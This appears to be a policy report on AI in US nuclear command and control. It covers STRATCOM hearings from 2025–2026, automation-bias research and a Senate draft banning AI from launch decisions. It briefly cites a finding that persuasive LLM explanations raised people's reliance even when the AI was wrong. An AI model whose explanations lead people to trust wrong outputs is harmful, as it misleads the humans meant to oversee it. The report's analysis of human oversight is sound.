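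Having the tool explain its ranking may backfire. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely on AI more, and that much of the increase came from trials where the AI was wrong. Showing the officer the raw radar track is probably safer than showing a written explanation of it.

These experiments measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Together, though, they suggest that a great deal depends on whether the officer has something to check the ranking against. Once radars detect a missile, the officer is in roughly the cadets' position. Before that, when a fast ranking would be most tempting, the officer is closer to someone guessing about a film.

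Training data is a separate problem because nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Any tool would have to be trained on tests, space launches and simulations. At the hearing, Whiting told Sen. Banks that current systems are "optimized against traditional ballistic missiles", not against the newer types that other countries are fielding. A model trained on past launches would tend to have the same weakness.

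Agahi argues that software may be good at detecting a launch and bad at judging whether it is a threat, because the judgment requires political and military knowledge. The standard example is September 26, 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. He was relying on his knowledge of American strategy, which the sensors could not provide.

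### The officers' replies

Three officers had responded to such worries earlier in March 2025, on a panel about AI in NC3 that TWZ attended at the Air & Space Forces Association's Warfare Symposium. Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force said that "robust testing, validation, and implementing oversight mechanisms" could reduce the risks. Testing would help a lot with false alarms, because satellites detect plenty of ordinary launches and an evaluator can count how often the tool mistakes them for attacks, but it can't establish how the tool would perform in an actual attack.

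The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing was sound. But Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. A very accurate warning tool could therefore leave officers poorly prepared for its rare mistakes.

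Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman, who directs planning at Air Force Global Strike Command, said the next NC3 system had to include AI because it can process data quickly. He wanted a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and corrupted data might go unnoticed. This is a good reason to have a person there, but that person needs a second source, because someone reading the same corrupted feed is no better off than the software.

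In Neuman's example, AI would choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the President to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of a hundred paths an enemy had compromised. For the same reason, the operator could not check the AI's choice of route. The operator could still verify the content of the order, and Neuman did say that the human should make sure the transmitted data is "exactly right". That may be enough for the "executing" half of the promise, provided a bad route can only delay the message and another route is available.

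Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, gave the simplest answer. He said people shouldn't worry about AI because the President will always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. This addresses the fear of a machine that launches by itself, but not the problem with the ranking tool. The President would receive the ranking through several other people, and would have less time than the warning officer and much less training in reading sensor data. If the officer failed to catch the error, the President would be unlikely to catch it.

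None of this shows that officers would do better without the tool. In 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot the plane down. The tool could mislead a calm officer if its ranking were bad, but it could just as easily steady a frightened one if the ranking were accurate.

The West Point experiment suggests one simple precaution. Its cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which may partly explain why they resisted the bad advice, although the study didn't test this. STRATCOM could require the same of its warning officers by hiding the ranking until they had recorded their own judgment. That would add some seconds in a crisis. A senator could ask in open session whether such a rule exists without discussing anything secret.

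## Adm. Correll's hearings and Senate action on AI, October 2025 to December 2026

Vice Adm. Richard Correll discussed AI on October 30, 2025, when the Senate Armed Services Committee considered his nomination to succeed Gen. Cotton. Nobody had mentioned AI aloud at the open sessions of Cotton's last two posture hearings. Correll, a career submariner, had been STRATCOM's deputy commander since 2022 and knew its plans.

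### The nomination hearing

Sen. Tim Kaine's last question to Correll was about AI, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nomination of* (2025). He asked Correll to elaborate on a point he had made in private, that AI could give a military an advantage in data, which would lead to an advantage in decisions and then in war. Correll replied that the military had to be "very deliberate" and that a human would "always be in the loop" as the decision-maker. He added that the country that best managed vast quantities of data to provide "decision-ready information" would gain a significant advantage.

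In his written statement seven months earlier, Cotton had promised human involvement in actions critical to informing the President as well as in carrying out the decision. Correll mentioned only the decision, as Cotton had in Omaha in 2024. Correll's answer was short and spoken, so it is weak evidence of a change in policy, but it does suggest that STRATCOM's leaders use the narrower version when they speak without a text.

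The difference matters because a person or program has to remove most of the information to make it "decision-ready." During an attack, software might condense forty sensor and intelligence reports into one page and leave out two that conflict with the rest. If the President then made a decision from that page, it would satisfy Correll's spoken promise, but it would satisfy Cotton's written one only if a person had checked what the software left out.

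Correll gave a more modest example when Sen. Tommy Tuberville asked whether NC3 was safe from cyberattack. AI could analyze network traffic, detect where it wasn't flowing as expected and alert an operator to take a look. Cotton had put network defense first in his written statement, but Correll made it clearer that the software raises the alarm and the operator decides what to do. Such a program can't cut off a healthy link by itself, but it also doesn't help with an intrusion it fails to detect.

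Sen. King asked whether STRATCOM hires people to try to break into NC3, since in his experience chief information officers always report that everything is fine until somebody shows that it isn't. Correll said such exercises were part of the process and offered to give details in a classified setting. These exercises are probably the best test of AI used to defend a network, because the testers know what they did and can check whether the software detected it. A comparable test of a tool that warns of nuclear attack would be much harder to make realistic.

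King was also concerned about the President's preparation. He had taken part in two STRATCOM exercises that simulated a nuclear strike, and he understood that no president had joined one since Ronald Reagan. Correll believed the last to do so was Jimmy Carter in 1977. STRATCOM runs about 400 command and control exercises a year, and Correll had taken part in more than 100 of them. In a real emergency conference, well-practiced advisers would therefore brief a President who has sole authority to decide but might never have rehearsed. Such a president would probably rely heavily on the officers' summary, which is a good reason to protect the "informing" half of the promise.

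King then raised the possibility of an orbital weapon, which could cut Washington's warning time from 26 or 30 minutes to about five. Correll said STRATCOM's analysis accounted for this and that the country's assured ability to respond was not at risk. If he is right, a president could wait until after an attack to respond, and officers could then check their software's output. A president who wanted to fire before the weapon landed would have no time for such checks and the strongest reason to want AI's help.

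Before the hearing, Correll answered written questions, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Asked what he would consider before recommending the use of strategic forces, he wrote that it was "difficult to be precise" in advance, but the factors he listed included the President's objectives, the posture of US forces, the consequences of using or not using them, and the effects on American and allied interests. Software could be very good at reporting where the forces are, but it would have a much weaker basis for predicting what Russia or China would do after an American strike, because nobody has data on that.

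In the same answers, Correll described the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment as the manager of the NC3 portfolio. A test standard for AI in NC3 would therefore probably need that office's support as well as STRATCOM's. When asked about the major challenges he would face, he wrote about China and Russia acting together, aging forces and the electromagnetic spectrum, but did not mention AI.

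Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Nominee Wants More B-21s* quotes Correll on STRATCOM's work to build "an automated and AI-ready capability" to bridge certain gaps. This is poor evidence of a plan to use AI in nuclear decisions. The article next discusses a controversy that he promised to work on with other federal agencies, so he may well have been writing about the radio spectrum. "AI-ready" also suggests software that could have AI added later.

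### The March 2026 hearing

Correll took command in December 2025 and testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee the following March. According to The Washington Times (2026), he said AI, autonomous weapons, quantum communications and sensors were changing the character of war. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he made a similar point as commander at the DODIIS conference in Tampa, outlining how AI and autonomy were reshaping the threats the United States faces. Cotton had argued at the same conference in 2024 that STRATCOM needed its own AI. The two arguments are compatible, since a rival's AI is a reason to want one's own. But Correll's focuses on threats, and an audience worried about falling behind is less likely to ask who checks STRATCOM's own software.

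On March 26 Correll appeared before the full Senate Armed Services Committee with Gen. Whiting, who was attending his last posture hearing. The open session lasted almost two hours, and nobody discussed AI in NC3. The term "AI" appears only twice in the committee's transcript. Whiting said commercial companies wanted to put data centers in space for AI, and Sen. Rosen named AI for weapons design as one of the programs that help scientists assess warheads without explosive tests. The war with Iran, nuclear testing, submarine delays and Golden Dome took up much of the morning, and a classified session followed.

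Sen. Fischer again came closest to the subject of AI when she asked Correll whether he saw ways to strengthen NC3 modernization. He answered that STRATCOM had developed an "analytic model" of the threats to NC3, which gives the Pentagon "decision quality information" about future investments. The model supports decisions about what to buy, not nuclear decisions, and Correll did not say it uses AI.

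The model deals with five threats Correll listed in his opening statement: cyberattack, attacks on satellites, interference with the electromagnetic spectrum, new kinds of missile, and weak supply chains. He told Fischer he had put cyber first on purpose. At his nomination hearing he had named only the first four. Supply chains could matter a great deal for AI, because a contractor may build a tool on data or AI models from elsewhere, and an enemy could corrupt them before STRATCOM saw the product. Correll did not mention this case, so it isn't clear whether his model covers it.

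Fischer then asked about emerging technologies from the private sector. Correll described the REACH facility, associated with the University of Nebraska, through which STRATCOM brings in smaller companies and considers how it might use their technology. He said it covers both NC3 and the electromagnetic spectrum. An AI tool from a small company could well enter NC3 this way. A trial is the best time to demand figures on false alarms and missed attacks, because no crew depends on the tool yet and STRATCOM can still reject it. Nobody asked Correll what a company must prove before its product moves from a trial into service.

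Searching the transcript for "artificial intelligence" may also miss some relevant answers. In March, when Sen. Jeanne Shaheen asked about Iranian hackers, Correll said the military needed to sense when a sophisticated intruder was changing the traffic patterns on a network, and then send the right experts to deal with it. He didn't mention AI in that answer, though in October he had suggested using it for almost exactly this job.

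Whiting's testimony on missile warning suggests that the military will want more software there too. He told Sen. Joni Ernst that three new groups of satellites, in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits, would be able to follow a missile from launch to impact. That should help while officers wait for radar data, but officers could also be tempted to treat agreement between satellites as confirmation, even though satellites that all look for heat can't replace the radar's independent check.

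Correll also told Sen. Dan Sullivan that Golden Dome's managers were combining information from existing sensors into a "data layer" and planned to demonstrate its command and control technology that summer. The case for automation is stronger in missile defense than in nuclear strike planning because the shield's operators may have to fire interceptors within minutes. The risk is that the two systems share data, so a mistake that is tolerable when it only wastes an interceptor could also end up in a warning to the President, where it might not be tolerable.

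U.S. Strategic Command (2026) published Correll's opening remarks in its magazine and linked to his posture statement, which the committee's transcript omits. In those remarks, he spoke of "adapting to rapid technological change" but did not repeat the promise about human control.

### The Senate committee's rules for military AI

Eleven weeks later, on June 10, 2026, the same committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA, which would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the idea to the bill that Sen. Markey and Rep. Lieu introduced in 2023, which also had a Republican sponsor, Rep. Ken Buck.

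The committee's text mostly follows a bill that Sens. Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8. Both are Democrats, but the Republican majority included the language in the defense bill's base text, so the rules had support from both parties at that stage. The committee's text also draws heavily on a bill by Sen. Kelly and Rep. Suhas Subramanyam. Sens. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had each proposed their own rules.

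Reed, Kelly and Gillibrand were all listed as present at the March hearing. Reed and Kelly asked about nuclear testing, a missile test range, Golden Dome and Chinese satellites, and Gillibrand asked nothing in open session. Within three months, all three had sponsored or cosponsored bills on military AI. The lack of questions about AI in March is therefore very weak evidence of what the senators cared about, and the hearing probably had little to do with the rules.

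If Congress enacts the ban, it would be binding law, unlike a commander's promise or the "should not" in the fiscal year 2025 NDAA. But it covers less than Cotton's written promise because, like Correll's answer to Kaine, it applies to the decision but not to the work of informing the President.

The committee also left out a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Gillibrand had proposed one in a bill on June 2, and the 2023 bill had also covered targeting. This omission may matter more to STRATCOM than the ban on launch decisions, because STRATCOM has never proposed letting AI decide on a launch, but Cotton wanted to use AI to help draw up options for the President within minutes.

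A broad ban might forbid software that catches a planner's errors in targeting, which involves a lot of routine calculation, such as matching weapons to sites and working out flight times. But the choice of targets largely determines how many people die and whether the other side sees a strike as limited, and a president with a few minutes to choose among three options has no time to revise them. Requiring a human planner to approve each target, and to be able to explain it without relying on the software's recommendation, would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the danger. Because this would take time, it would work better for plans made in advance than for new ones made during an attack.

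The draft's general rules might fill some of these gaps. They would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". This phrase comes from an existing Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and has never been clearly defined. The committee tried to define it by requiring that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

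These requirements would be useful for missile warning. Officers could judge how far to trust the software from a record of every time it ranked a harmless heat source as an attack, and a record of near misses would help even if nobody outside the Pentagon saw it. But the rules seem to be written mainly for autonomous weapons, and a program that only ranks warnings doesn't use force. Whether the Pentagon would apply them to decision support in NC3 could depend on how it interprets the final text. An off switch would also be of little use to an officer who doesn't know that the software is wrong.

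Testing is another weak point. The committee's draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for the difficult work of showing that systems perform as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request that year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, which might soon leave it with far fewer people.

In its draft, the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. Clear limits can help adoption, as Cotton argued in Omaha, but they can also make people less careful about everything the limits don't cover, which here includes most of what the President would see before deciding.

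The committee's approval in June did not make the rules law. As of December 3, 2026, Congress was still weighing what to include in the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).
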